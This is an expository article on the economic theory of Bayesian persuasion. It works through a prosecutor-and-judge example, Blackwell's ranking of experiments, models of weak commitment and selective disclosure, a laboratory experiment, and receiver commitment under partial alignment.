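# Bayesian persuasion when the sender chooses the experiment: the classical model and worst-case regret

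## What is at stake when an interested party chooses the experiment?

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influencing a decision by choosing the evidence that the decision-maker will see. For example, a drug company designs the trial that a regulator will use to rule on its drug, or a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order before a judge gives a verdict. The theory calls the party who chooses the evidence the sender and the party who acts on it the receiver. The receiver understands how the evidence was produced and revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the theory its name and standard form.

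Kamenica and Gentzkow asked how much a sender can gain when the receiver simply responds to what he sees. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2026), Bergemann, Gan and Li show what the receiver can do about it, in particular by announcing in advance how he will treat the evidence, when he knows neither what the sender wants nor what evidence she can produce. Both lines of work use the same few concepts, which a courtroom example can introduce.

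### The judge and the prosecutor

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant, who is either guilty or innocent. Guilt and innocence are the two possible states, where a state is a fact that matters for the decision and that nobody knows yet. Before seeing any evidence, the judge and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. This shared starting belief is called the prior.

The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict (convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent) and 0 for an unjust one. He therefore convicts when guilt looks more likely than innocence, and is indifferent at even odds. Real criminal courts require far more than even odds to convict, but treating the two errors as equally bad keeps the arithmetic simple. The prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if he acquits, regardless of whether the defendant is guilty.

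The prosecutor investigates before the verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow have in mind choices such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. Each choice amounts to an experiment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible result in each state. The result is the signal, and the judge's belief after seeing it is his posterior. In his survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) lists "information structure" and "data-generating process" among the other names for an experiment, and uses "signal" for the experiment rather than its result.

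Suppose the prosecutor orders a forensic test that reports a match for 70 per cent of guilty defendants and for 10 per cent of innocent ones. Of 100 defendants like this one, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, and the test sorts them as follows.

| Signal | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Posterior probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 21 | 7 | 28 | 21/28 = 0.75 |
| No match | 9 | 63 | 72 | 9/72 = 0.125 |
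| All defendants | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0.30 (the prior) |

A match raises the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.75, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.125. Weighted by how often each signal occurs, the two posteriors average to the prior: 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.125 = 0.30. This would be true of any test, because a test sorts the 30 guilty defendants into groups without changing how many there are. A distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior is called "Bayes plausible".

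Every experiment produces a Bayes-plausible set of posteriors. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any Bayes-plausible set there is an experiment that produces it. In that experiment, the probability of a signal in a given state is the posterior probability of the state after that signal, times the overall probability of the signal, divided by the prior probability of the state. For a match when the defendant is guilty, this gives 0.75 × 0.28 / 0.3 = 0.7, the 70 per cent the example started from.

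The converse simplifies the prosecutor's problem. Instead of searching through every combination of witnesses and laboratory tests, one can treat her as choosing the judge's posteriors directly, subject only to the averaging condition. That condition means she cannot make a rational judge more suspicious on average, so any signal that raises his suspicion has to come with another that lowers it. Within that constraint, she can choose how far apart the posteriors lie and how often each one occurs.

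### What information is worth to the judge

With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. He is right about the 70 per cent who are innocent, so his expected payoff is 0.7. If an investigation revealed the truth every time, he would always give the just verdict and get 1, so full information is worth 0.3 to him.

The forensic test falls in between. If there is a match, he convicts and is right with probability 0.75. If there is no match, he acquits and is right with probability 0.875. His expected payoff is 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.875 = 0.84, so the test is worth 0.14.

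So far, better evidence has helped the prosecutor. She gets no convictions without an investigation, a conviction 28 per cent of the time with the forensic test, and 30 per cent of the time with full revelation. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that she can do better with a suitably incomplete investigation, which leads the judge to convict 60 per cent of the time. His expected payoff is then 0.7, the same as with no investigation. Full revelation would add 0.3 to that, and her choice of experiment determines how much of this gain he receives.

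### When one experiment is more informative than another

Now suppose the laboratory is careless and reports the opposite of the true test result one time in four, whether or not the defendant is guilty. It now reports a match for 60 per cent of guilty defendants (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) and 30 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the judge sees 39 reported matches, of which 18 are for guilty people, so a reported match raises his posterior probability of guilt only to 0.46. If no match is reported, his posterior is 0.20. Both posteriors are closer to the prior of 0.3 than they would be if the laboratory reported accurately.

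The careless version is a "garbling" of the original test, meaning that one can produce it from the original by adding noise unrelated to the state. A garbling is less informative than the original in the ranking named after the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) showed that if one experiment can reproduce another through added randomisation, every decision-maker does at least as well with the first, whatever his payoffs. It also proved the converse when there are only two states, as in the courtroom: if every decision-maker does at least as well with the first experiment, the second must be a garbling of it. The paper left the converse open for more than two states, but it holds there too. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* sets out this equivalence and a third equivalent condition, that the more informative experiment spreads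 the posteriors further apart.

"At least as well" allows for ties. The careless laboratory's test moves the judge's belief from 0.3 to either 0.46 or 0.20, but neither posterior passes 0.5, so he always acquits and his payoff is back at 0.7. The test is informative, but information has value to a decision-maker only when it sometimes changes what he does.

Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked. For example, a search for camera footage might incriminate half of the guilty and none of the innocent, while an alibi check clears half of the innocent and none of the guilty. The search is valuable to the judge in the example because it identifies 15 guilty defendants in every 100 and raises his payoff to 0.85. The alibi check is useless to him because a defendant whom it fails to clear is guilty with probability 0.46, so he acquits anyway. A harsher judge might think that freeing a guilty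 person is ten times as bad as convicting an innocent one. Without evidence he convicts everybody, and the search never changes his verdict, because the probability of guilt is still 0.18 when it finds no footage. The alibi check, however, saves 35 innocent defendants in every 100 from conviction. Since the two judges disagree about which experiment is more valuable, neither is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense. One response, taken in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022), is to require agreement only within a narrower class of decision-makers.

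For a receiver who always takes the best action given his belief, a more informative experiment is never worse, and full revelation is best. No real prosecutor can discover the whole truth in every case, so Kamenica and Gentzkow redefine the state as the result of the most informative investigation the prosecutor could carry out. "Full revelation" then means revealing everything she can find. Their prosecutor can also run any garbled version of that investigation. Bergemann and colleagues allow for tighter limits. Their sender's feasible set, the collection of experiments she can run, may contain only a handful of options with nothing in between.

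### Choosing the experiment is different from lying about the result

The law obliges the prosecutor in the example to report the full outcome of her investigation. She does not forge, hide or misreport anything, and her influence comes entirely from choosing which investigation to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. The prosecutor will disclose evidence against the accused willingly because it helps her case.

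This honesty separates Bayesian persuasion from older theories of strategic communication. In "cheap talk", which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982, an informed sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver must decide how much to believe. In the disclosure models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, the sender must tell the truth but can leave some of it out. A sender who can commit to an experiment and to reporting its result is in a stronger position than the senders in these models, because the receiver has no reason to doubt the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that she gains at least as much as she would in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior.

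The assumption is strong, but less so than it looks. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender sees the result privately and may withhold it, as long as the receiver knows which experiment she ran and can verify whatever she reports. The argument also allows a second round of investigation. As Kamenica explains, a plan such as "order a DNA test if the first witness is unconvincing" is a larger experiment that the prosecutor can choose at the start. But the argument does require the prosecutor to control all the evidence. A witness who comes forward unexpectedly would upset her plan, since she would have to disclose the testimony even when it hurts her case.

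Drug trial sponsors can influence the evidence both by choosing the experiment and by concealing disappointing results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, says that most industry-initiated trials are controlled by the company that pays for them. It warns that undue influence can lead to an inappropriate comparison treatment or overly narrow criteria for admitting patients. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) tried to separate the effects of design and concealment using trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that compared the same drugs under different funders. A drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of the gap came from unfavourable trials that were not published, and observable design features, such as dosage, trial length and the mix of patients,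 explained little of it.

Oostrom held the set of drugs in each comparison fixed, so the 49 per cent leaves out the choice of which rival to test against and does not show that the choice of experiment is harmless. She found separately that companies pick weaker comparison drugs. She also found a smaller sponsorship effect after medical journals began requiring researchers, in 2005, to register trials in advance. Registration makes it harder to withhold a result but leaves the company free to choose the design, so a registered trial is quite close to the situation the theory describes.

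Other settings are similar. A firm decides in advance what information it will collect for performance reviews. A school decides how coarse its grades will be before employers see them. A tobacco company commissions outside studies of the health effects of smoking and has some control over how precise they are.

### Who moves first

So far the judge has waited for the evidence and then done whatever seemed best. This is the classical model of Bayesian persuasion, and its order of play is:

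1. The sender chooses an experiment, and the receiver sees which one she chose.
2. The experiment produces a signal, with probabilities that depend on the state.
3. The receiver sees the signal, forms his posterior and takes the action that is best for him at that belief.

The receiver has essentially no strategy here. Kamenica calls his behaviour "mechanical", and the sender can predict it perfectly and design her experiment around it. The prosecutor knows that the judge will convict whenever his posterior probability of guilt is above 0.5, regardless of which experiment produced it.

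Bergemann and colleagues study a different order, in which the receiver speaks first:

1. The receiver publicly commits to a decision rule.
2. The sender, who has seen the rule, chooses an experiment from her feasible set.
3. The experiment produces a signal, and the receiver forms his posterior.
4. The receiver takes the action that his rule prescribes.

A decision rule in this sense may depend on both the experiment the sender chose and the resulting posterior, and it may prescribe a lottery over actions instead of a single action. For instance, a judge could announce that he will convict at a posterior of 0.75 if the prosecutor ordered the forensic test, but acquit at the same posterior if she relied on a single eyewitness when the test was available. In the classical model he could not carry out this threat, because he would convict once he believed guilt was three times as likely as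 innocence.

If the receiver commits to the myopic rule, taking whichever action is best at the realised belief regardless of the experiment, the sender faces the same judge as in the classical model and chooses the same experiment. Commitment therefore cannot hurt the receiver, and it can help him because it lets him reward the sender for a good experiment or penalise her for a bad one, whether by threatening her with the verdict she likes least or by fixing a quota of convictions in advance. A rule of this kind will sometimes require him to act against the evidence, so he needs some means of binding himself to it, such as a statute, a published policy or a reputation he wants to keep.

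Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this order with a chief executive who is cutting staff. Each division manager designs the plan for evaluating their own employees, and may care about the division's size as well as the firm's value. The chief executive announces how the evaluations will translate into dismissals before any manager has drawn up a plan.

Drug regulation in the US offers a partial example. Under the guidance *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a company can ask the medicines regulator, the FDA, to agree to critical elements of a trial's design, such as the entry criteria, doses, endpoints and planned analyses. The company must ask before the trial begins. Once the FDA agrees, it will not change its position on those elements unless a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the product's safety or effectiveness, comes to light after the trial has started. The agreement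 does not commit the FDA to approve the product, even if the company follows the protocol exactly.

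## What happens in classical Bayesian persuasion, where the receiver cannot commit?

In the classical model, the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor knows this. Her choice of investigation can give him any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior of 0.3. To find her best investigation, Kamenica and Gentzkow calculate her payoff at each posterior and then find the distribution with the highest expected payoff.

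### What a posterior is worth to the sender

Let μ be the judge's posterior probability of guilt and v(μ) the prosecutor's payoff when he acts on it. Since she cares only about convictions, v(μ) = 0 when μ is below 0.5 and v(μ) = 1 when μ is 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge does what the sender prefers. The assumption matters little because, if he acquitted at even odds, the prosecutor would aim for a posterior of 0.501 and her conviction rate would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point.

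An experiment is worth the average of v over the posteriors it produces. The forensic test, which leads to a conviction 28 per cent of the time, is worth 0.28. On a graph of v, the straight line joining the points at the test's two posteriors, 0.125 and 0.75, has this height at the prior of 0.3. Every experiment with two signals gives such a line, and the prosecutor wants the one that is highest at the prior.

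The highest attainable points for all possible priors form a second curve, V, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure of v. It is the lowest concave curve that never falls below v, like a string pulled tight over the graph. Economists call this construction concavification, and Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had already used it to study repeated games. The sender's best experiment gives her an expected payoff equal to V at the prior, so she gains from persuasion exactly when V is higher than v there.

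For the prosecutor, V(μ) equals 2μ up to μ = 0.5 and 1 above that. At the prior of 0.3, v is 0 and V is 0.6, so the best investigation raises her conviction rate from zero to 60 per cent.

### The prosecutor's best experiment

The same answer follows from working through her choices one at a time.

1. Two signals are enough. If two different signals both led to a conviction, she could merge them without changing any verdict. Each signal therefore amounts to a recommendation, either to convict or to acquit.
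2. The signal that leads to acquittal should leave no doubt about innocence. The prosecutor gains nothing when the judge acquits a guilty defendant, and moving that defendant into the incriminated group would make the judge more willing to convict everyone in it. The lower posterior is therefore 0.
3. The incriminating signal should be only just strong enough. At any posterior above 0.5, she could add a few more innocent defendants to the group and still get her convictions. The upper posterior is therefore 0.5.
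4. The posteriors must average to the prior. If p is the probability of the incriminating signal, then 0.5 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 0.3, so p = 0.6.
5. The rule for recovering an experiment from its posteriors then gives the incriminating signal a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for a guilty defendant and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for an innocent one.

For 100 defendants, the investigation gives these results.

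| Signal | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Posterior probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | Convict |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though he knows that only 30 per cent are guilty. He is right about half of those he convicts and all of those he acquits, so his payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. He would get the same payoff by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

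The judge makes no mistake in reasoning. He knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, and he allows for this when he updates his beliefs. But each defendant he convicts is as likely to be innocent as guilty, so he would do equally well by acquitting. The 40 acquittals are correct, but he would have acquitted those defendants without the investigation.

Both features of the solution hold beyond the courtroom example. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when a receiver takes the action the sender likes least in every state, he is certain it is the right one. They also show that, apart from some special cases, he is indifferent between two actions whenever the sender's best experiment leaves him unsure of the state.

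### When persuasion pays

The concave closure is easy to draw with two states but hard with many, so Kamenica and Gentzkow also give conditions for the sender to benefit from persuasion that can be checked directly. First, there must be information the sender would share, meaning that if she held it privately, she would want the receiver to act on it instead of on the prior. Second, the receiver must prefer his default action, the one he takes without evidence, strongly enough that a slight change in his beliefs does not alter it. The sender can then design an experiment that sometimes gives strong good news and otherwise gives bad news too weak to change his action. If the receiver has finitely many actions, the second condition holds at almost every prior.

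The prosecutor satisfies both conditions at a prior of 0.3. At a prior of 0.6 she fails the first, because the judge already convicts everyone and no evidence could raise the conviction rate. She therefore investigates nothing, and 40 per cent of the people he convicts are innocent.

The shape of v can also determine how much the sender reveals. She does best by revealing nothing if v is concave, because spreading the posteriors apart never helps her, and by revealing everything if v is convex, because spreading them apart never hurts her. The prosecutor's v is a step function, which is neither concave nor convex, so she reveals part of the truth.

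### When the receiver gains

An experiment benefits the receiver only if some signal makes him strictly prefer an action other than his default. The prosecutor makes sure this never happens, because she gains from wrongful convictions.

Suppose instead that convicting a guilty defendant is worth 1 to the prosecutor and convicting an innocent one is worth b. If b is positive, however small, she chooses the same experiment as before, because each additional wrongful conviction still raises her payoff. If b is even slightly negative, she prefers an investigation that reveals the truth, and the judge's payoff rises from 0.7 to 1. A prosecutor who cares mostly about convicting the guilty can therefore be as bad for the judge as one who cares only about winning, as long as she gains something from a wrongful conviction.

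Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump in an example about lobbying. A politician wants to set a policy at the socially best level, ω, which nobody yet knows. A lobbyist wants the policy to be αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed level that her industry favours and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to ω. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one they prefer. The lobbyist commissions a study that fully reveals ω if α is above one half, and no study if α is below it. How extreme ω* is doesn't affect her choice, because it adds a loss that no study can reduce.

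In this example the lobbyist never pays for a slanted study, but industry-funded research often seems to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest three reasons: the audience is not fully rational, the sponsors cannot commit to leaving the results unaltered, or the sponsors' payoffs differ from those in the example.

A receiver with more than two actions can also gain. For example, suppose a judge acquits when the probability of guilt is below 1/3, gives a light sentence between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives a heavy one above that. If the prosecutor values a light sentence at 1 and a heavy one at 3, her best experiment leads to posteriors of 0 and 2/3. At 2/3 the judge strictly prefers punishing the defendant to acquitting, so he benefits from the evidence. If she values a light sentence at 2, she aims for a posterior of 1/3 instead and he gains nothing. Private information can also help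 a receiver, because a sender who cannot predict his response cannot leave him indifferent.

### When the sender cannot run every experiment

Suppose the forensic test is the most informative investigation the prosecutor can run, but she can also run any noisier version of it. She now aims for posteriors of 0.125, the lowest the test can produce, and 0.5. For these to average to 0.3, the higher one must occur with probability 0.467. She could achieve this with a looser laboratory standard that also declares a match in 7 out of every 27 cases that would otherwise produce none. The conviction rate rises from 28 to 46.7 per cent, and the judge's payoff falls from 0.84 to 0.7. With the limit on her investigation, the prosecutor wins fewer convictions than the original 60 per cent, but the judge is no better off.

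The judge does benefit if she cannot add noise. When her only choices are the test as it stands and no investigation, she runs the test and he gets 0.84. If she could also order the search for camera footage, she would still pick the test, because it produces convictions in 28 per cent of cases and the search in only 15 per cent. The judge would slightly prefer the search, which is worth 0.85 to him, but in the classical model he cannot steer her towards it. He might be able to if he could commit to a decision rule in advance.

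The sender's freedom to choose any experiment also matters in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a seller who designs a free trial. If she can choose any trial, she sorts consumers into those who are sure the product is not for them and those who are only just willing to buy, and she captures the whole consumer surplus. This result would not hold if she had to choose from a narrower family of trials.

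### What the model assumes

The 60 per cent conviction rate depends on four assumptions. The prosecutor knows the judge's preferences, shares a prior with the judge, can choose any experiment, and is committed both to running the experiment she announces and to reporting its result.

The prosecutor's best experiment leaves the judge only just willing to convict, so a small error about his prior or his standard of proof can lose her every conviction. If his prior were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the incriminating signal would raise his belief in guilt only to 0.44, and he would convict nobody. The same would happen if he shared her prior but required a probability of 0.55 to convict. A prosecutor who is unsure of the judge's standard therefore has a reason to supply stronger evidence than is optimal in the model.

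The sender's commitment can fail if she can interfere with the report, or if she secretly looks for more evidence and discloses only what helps her.

### A report that the sender can sometimes rewrite

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who may be able to interfere with the result of her experiment. She publicly announces an experiment, which an institution such as a laboratory or a central bank then carries out. With probability χ the institution is independent and the receiver sees the genuine result. Otherwise the sender learns the state and sends whatever message she likes. The receiver cannot tell which has happened. The model is Bayesian persuasion when χ is 1 and cheap talk when χ is 0.

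Suppose that the prosecutor can sometimes pressure the laboratory in this way, and that whenever she can, she has it report an incriminating result. The judge allows for this, so the genuine test must incriminate fewer innocent people to keep his posterior at 0.5. If the laboratory is independent 80 per cent of the time, the genuine test must incriminate 2/7 of the innocent instead of 3/7. Her interference brings the total share of innocent people incriminated back to 3/7, so the conviction rate is still 60 per cent.

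This works only while the genuine test can be made stricter. At χ = 4/7 the test already incriminates no innocent defendants. If χ falls any further, even a perfect test leaves the judge's posterior below 0.5 after an incriminating report, so he acquits everyone and the conviction rate drops from 60 per cent to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues show that a sudden collapse like this occurs at some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender and receiver are in conflict, meaning that revealing the truth would not always get the sender her best outcome. For almost all preferences, though, the collapse does not happen right next to full credibility, and a sender who is very nearly committed does about as well as one who is fully committed.

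The judge gets 0.7 on either side of the threshold, but other receivers can benefit when the sender loses credibility. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment of 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small investment of 1 if the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, and no investment if it is below 1/4.

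When the bank is fully credible, the leader's best report produces posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4. Average investment is 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as without a report. If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, that report is no longer believable, and the leader's best option is a report that reveals the truth. Average investment falls to 1.33, while the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. If credibility falls below two-thirds, the leader can do no better than say nothing, and investment drops to 1.

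The firm gains because the original report left out bad news that it could have used. At a posterior of 1/4, the firm was still willing to make a small investment. The less credible leader has to reveal the worst news to make her good news believable. The prosecutor has no such news left to reveal, because her original experiment already clears only people who are certainly innocent.

### Secret tests and selective disclosure

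Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who has run her best experiment never wants to generate more information, whatever the first result was. This holds if she must report what she finds, but it can fail if she can hide unwelcome results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025) study that case in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. Their sender commits to a public first experiment, then may run further experiments in secret and choose which results to disclose, though she cannot falsify them. Only she knows how many extra experiments she can run.

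The main example in Dai and colleagues' paper is drug companies, which must register certain trials before approval but sometimes delay or conceal the results of later ones. The paper cites DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, who found that only 40.9 per cent of the 4,209 trials due to report results in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

If the receiver knows the sender's capacity, secrecy does not hurt the sender. A prosecutor who can run exactly three extra tests can run three uninformative ones and disclose them all, which proves she has hidden nothing. If the receiver does not know the capacity, the outcome depends on whether the sender would like to reveal more at any of the posteriors that her best experiment produces.

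The prosecutor in the original example would not reveal anything more. When the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0, there is nothing left to reveal, and when it is 0.5, the judge already convicts. The prosecutor can therefore still get 60 per cent of defendants convicted, whatever the judge believes about her capacity.

The result changes for the judge with three verdicts when the prosecutor values a light sentence at 2 and a heavy one at 3. With full commitment, she induces a posterior of 1/3 with probability 0.9 and gets an expected payoff of 1.8. But at 1/3 she has a reason to run another test in secret. If it proves guilt, she discloses it and gets a heavy sentence. If it proves innocence, she says nothing and hopes to keep the light one. The judge understands this, so when she is silent his belief drops below 1/3 and he acquits, which hurts a prosecutor who had no further tests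 to run. Dai and colleagues show that no equilibrium gives her the full 1.8 if she is equally likely to have one extra test or none.

Their general theorem covers settings in which the sender always prefers higher actions and the receiver prefers higher actions in higher states. The sender can get her commitment payoff for every possible distribution of her capacity if and only if her best experiment never leaves the receiver at a belief where the sender would gain by proving that some state is true. Even when this condition fails, she comes close to that payoff in some equilibrium if the receiver is almost certain of her capacity.

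The theorem concerns the sender's best equilibrium, and there may be others. If there is no upper limit on the number of secret tests she might have run, Dai and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the receiver assumes the worst about anything left unproved and the sender reveals the truth at the outset. In the courtroom example, the judge then convicts in 30 per cent of cases and gets a payoff of 1. He achieves this through scepticism, without commitment, but only if he and the sender play that equilibrium.

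Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, go further by removing the public first experiment. All of the sender's investigations are private, the receiver does not know how many she can run, and she discloses only the results she likes. The paper proves that an equilibrium still exists in which she gets her full persuasion payoff if she can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a "punishing" response. This is a response that he would choose at some belief and that she never prefers to the actions he takes under Bayesian persuasion. One always exists if she cares only about the action and not the state; for the prosecutor, it is acquittal.

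In this equilibrium, the prosecutor repeats one kind of test as often as she can and shows the judge the most incriminating result. The judge knows he is seeing her best result, so the test has to be stricter than it would be under full commitment. Suppose she can run one or two tests with equal probability, and each test incriminates every guilty defendant and a share y of innocent ones. An innocent defendant is then incriminated with probability y if there is one test and 1 − (1 − y)² if there are two. The average of these two probabilities equals the required 3/7 when y is about 0.32. If the judge took an incriminating result at face value, he would put the probability of guilt at 0.57. Once he allows for selection, his posterior is 0.5, and he convicts 60 per cent of defendants as before.

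Arieli and Stewart show that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, and who may be unable to run any test, gets the full persuasion payoff only if the chance of having no test is no greater than the probability, in each state, of her least-preferred action under Bayesian persuasion. Under the prosecutor's best experiment, the judge never acquits a guilty defendant, so any chance of having no test rules out the full 60 per cent conviction rate. But a small chance lowers the rate only slightly. If no test is possible in 5 per cent of cases, the judge acquits in those cases, and the same strategy still yields convictions in 57 per cent of all cases.

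Their main theorem also gives the receiver great freedom in interpreting evidence he did not expect. A judge could acquit after seeing unexpected proof of guilt, which is hard to believe. Arieli and Stewart therefore also consider equilibria in which the receiver must accept what the evidence proves. For a sender who cares only about the action, their condition is then the same as Dai and colleagues' condition. The original prosecutor satisfies it, but the one tempted by heavy sentences does not.

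### The laboratory test

All of these results assume that the sender understands what commitment allows her to do. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested this assumption experimentally in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (*Econometrica*, 2022). According to their December 2021 manuscript, which gives the full design, they recruited 384 New York University undergraduates and assigned each a fixed role as sender or receiver.

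The game has the same structure as the courtroom example. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones, so the prior probability of red is 1/3. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. The receiver should guess red when the probability of red is at least 1/2. A fully committed sender does best by reporting "red" every time the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. The receiver should then guess red two-thirds of the time.

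In each round, the sender first used sliders to choose how likely each message ("red", "blue" or blank) would be for each colour, and the receiver saw this plan. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly revise the plan. The message came from the original plan with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise, so ρ measures the sender's commitment much as χ does in the model of Lipnowski and colleagues. Finally, the receiver guessed the colour. In half of the treatments the sender could send any message. In the other half the evidence was verifiable, so she could leave the message blank but could not name the wrong colour.

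Combining these two rules with ρ at 0.2, 0.8 and 1 gave six treatments. Fréchette and colleagues ran four sessions of each, with 25 paid rounds per session and new pairings every round, and based their analysis on the last ten rounds. To measure how much information senders provided, they used the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages were useless and 1 if they revealed the colour.

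| Type of evidence | Result | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | Observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | Predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable | Observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The theory predicts that the sender's commitment has opposite effects depending on whether her messages are verifiable. Without commitment, a receiver should not believe an unverifiable message, so commitment makes communication possible. When messages are verifiable, a receiver should treat a blank message as bad news, which forces an uncommitted sender to reveal the colour. Commitment then allows her to hide it some of the time. The observed correlations moved in the predicted directions, but the drop with verifiable messages was only 26 per cent of the predicted size.

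The secret revisions also fit the theory. With ρ at 0.8 and unverifiable messages, senders' original plans had an average correlation of 0.43, while their revised plans had one of 0.02. They had promised to report some blue balls honestly and broke the promise when they could revise their plans. With verifiable evidence, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99 because senders disclosed red balls that they had planned to conceal. Receivers also took the level of commitment into account. When messages were unverifiable and the plan was fully binding, they were about 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if the plan implied a posterior above 1/2 than if it implied one below. With ρ at 0.2, the difference was only 6 points.

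The largest departure from the theory came under full commitment. In theory, the type of evidence should not matter there, because a sender who cannot lie can produce the same result by leaving messages blank. Yet the correlation was 0.77 with verifiable evidence and 0.34 without it. In practice, a receiver can learn much more by insisting on verifiable evidence.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behave as if they had no commitment. They sorted the strategies in each of the two treatments with ρ at 0.8 into four groups. With unverifiable messages, 46 per cent of strategies were close to the predicted one, but in another 30 per cent the sender planned to report "red" whatever the colour, which told the receiver almost nothing. With verifiable evidence, 33 per cent of strategies revealed the colour at both stages. The same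 bias therefore reduces information under one rule and increases it under the other. A dislike of lying could not explain this, since it would make unverifiable messages more informative. The researchers also fitted a model to the fully committed treatments. It combined groups of typical strategies with random mistakes and reproduced 70 to 80 per cent of the gap.

The experiment does not show why some senders behave this way. They may have misunderstood commitment, held wrong beliefs about receivers, or found the first stage too complicated. Fréchette and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Nguyen (2017) in which senders chose from a short menu of ready-made strategies. A large share of them chose well given how receivers behaved, which is consistent with complexity playing a part.

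The receivers were not perfect Bayesians either. Most guessed red once the evidence passed a threshold, but that threshold varied from person to person, so a message that put the probability of red at exactly 1/2 persuaded only some of them. Given how these receivers behaved, a fully committed sender with unverifiable messages would have done best with a correlation of 0.60 instead of the theoretical 0.50. She would still have gained by hiding part of the truth, but would have had to reveal more than the classical model predicts.

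## How can a receiver who knows the sender obtain the best available experiment?

The judge can do better than in the classical model if he commits to a decision rule first. Bergemann and colleagues study this order of play and also give the sender some interest in a correct decision. They begin with the easier case, in which the receiver knows exactly what the sender wants and which experiments she can run.

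### A prosecutor who also wants just verdicts

Bergemann and colleagues assume "partial alignment". The sender's payoff is the receiver's payoff plus a bias that depends on the action he takes but not on the state:

v(a, ω) = u(a, ω) + B(a).

Here u is the receiver's payoff from action a in state ω, v is the sender's, and B is the bias, which can have any size or shape. The division manager whose staff the chief executive is cutting cares about the firm's value because the firm judges her on it. She may also want a large division for the status, a small one because it is easier to run, or a particular size in between. Any of these preferences fits the model because her extra payoff depends only on how many people stay. An auditor who gains from uncovering one particular kind of fraud does not fit it, because her extra payoff depends on whether the fraud took place.

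In the courtroom, suppose the prosecutor, like the judge, gets 1 for a just verdict. She also gets a bonus of b for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Her payoffs are then as follows.

| Verdict | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Convict | 1 + b | b |
| Acquit | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that the judge is myopic and that she can run any experiment. When his posterior probability of guilt μ is below 0.5 he acquits, and her expected payoff is 1 − μ. From 0.5 upwards he convicts, and it is μ + b. Both pieces are straight lines, so she never needs posteriors other than 0, 0.5 and 1, where the lines end. With b above zero, that leaves two serious candidates at the prior of 0.3:

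- Full revelation gives posteriors of 0 and 1. Every verdict is just and 30 per cent of defendants are convicted, so she gets 1 + 0.3b.
- The classical signal gives posteriors of 0 and 0.5. The judge is right 70 per cent of the time and convicts 60 per cent of defendants, so she gets 0.7 + 0.6b.

The second exceeds the first by 0.3(b − 1), because 30 innocent people in every 100 defendants are convicted under the classical signal but acquitted under full revelation. For each of them, she loses a just verdict, worth 1, and gains a bonus of b. She therefore reveals everything if b is below 1 and uses the classical signal if b is above 1.

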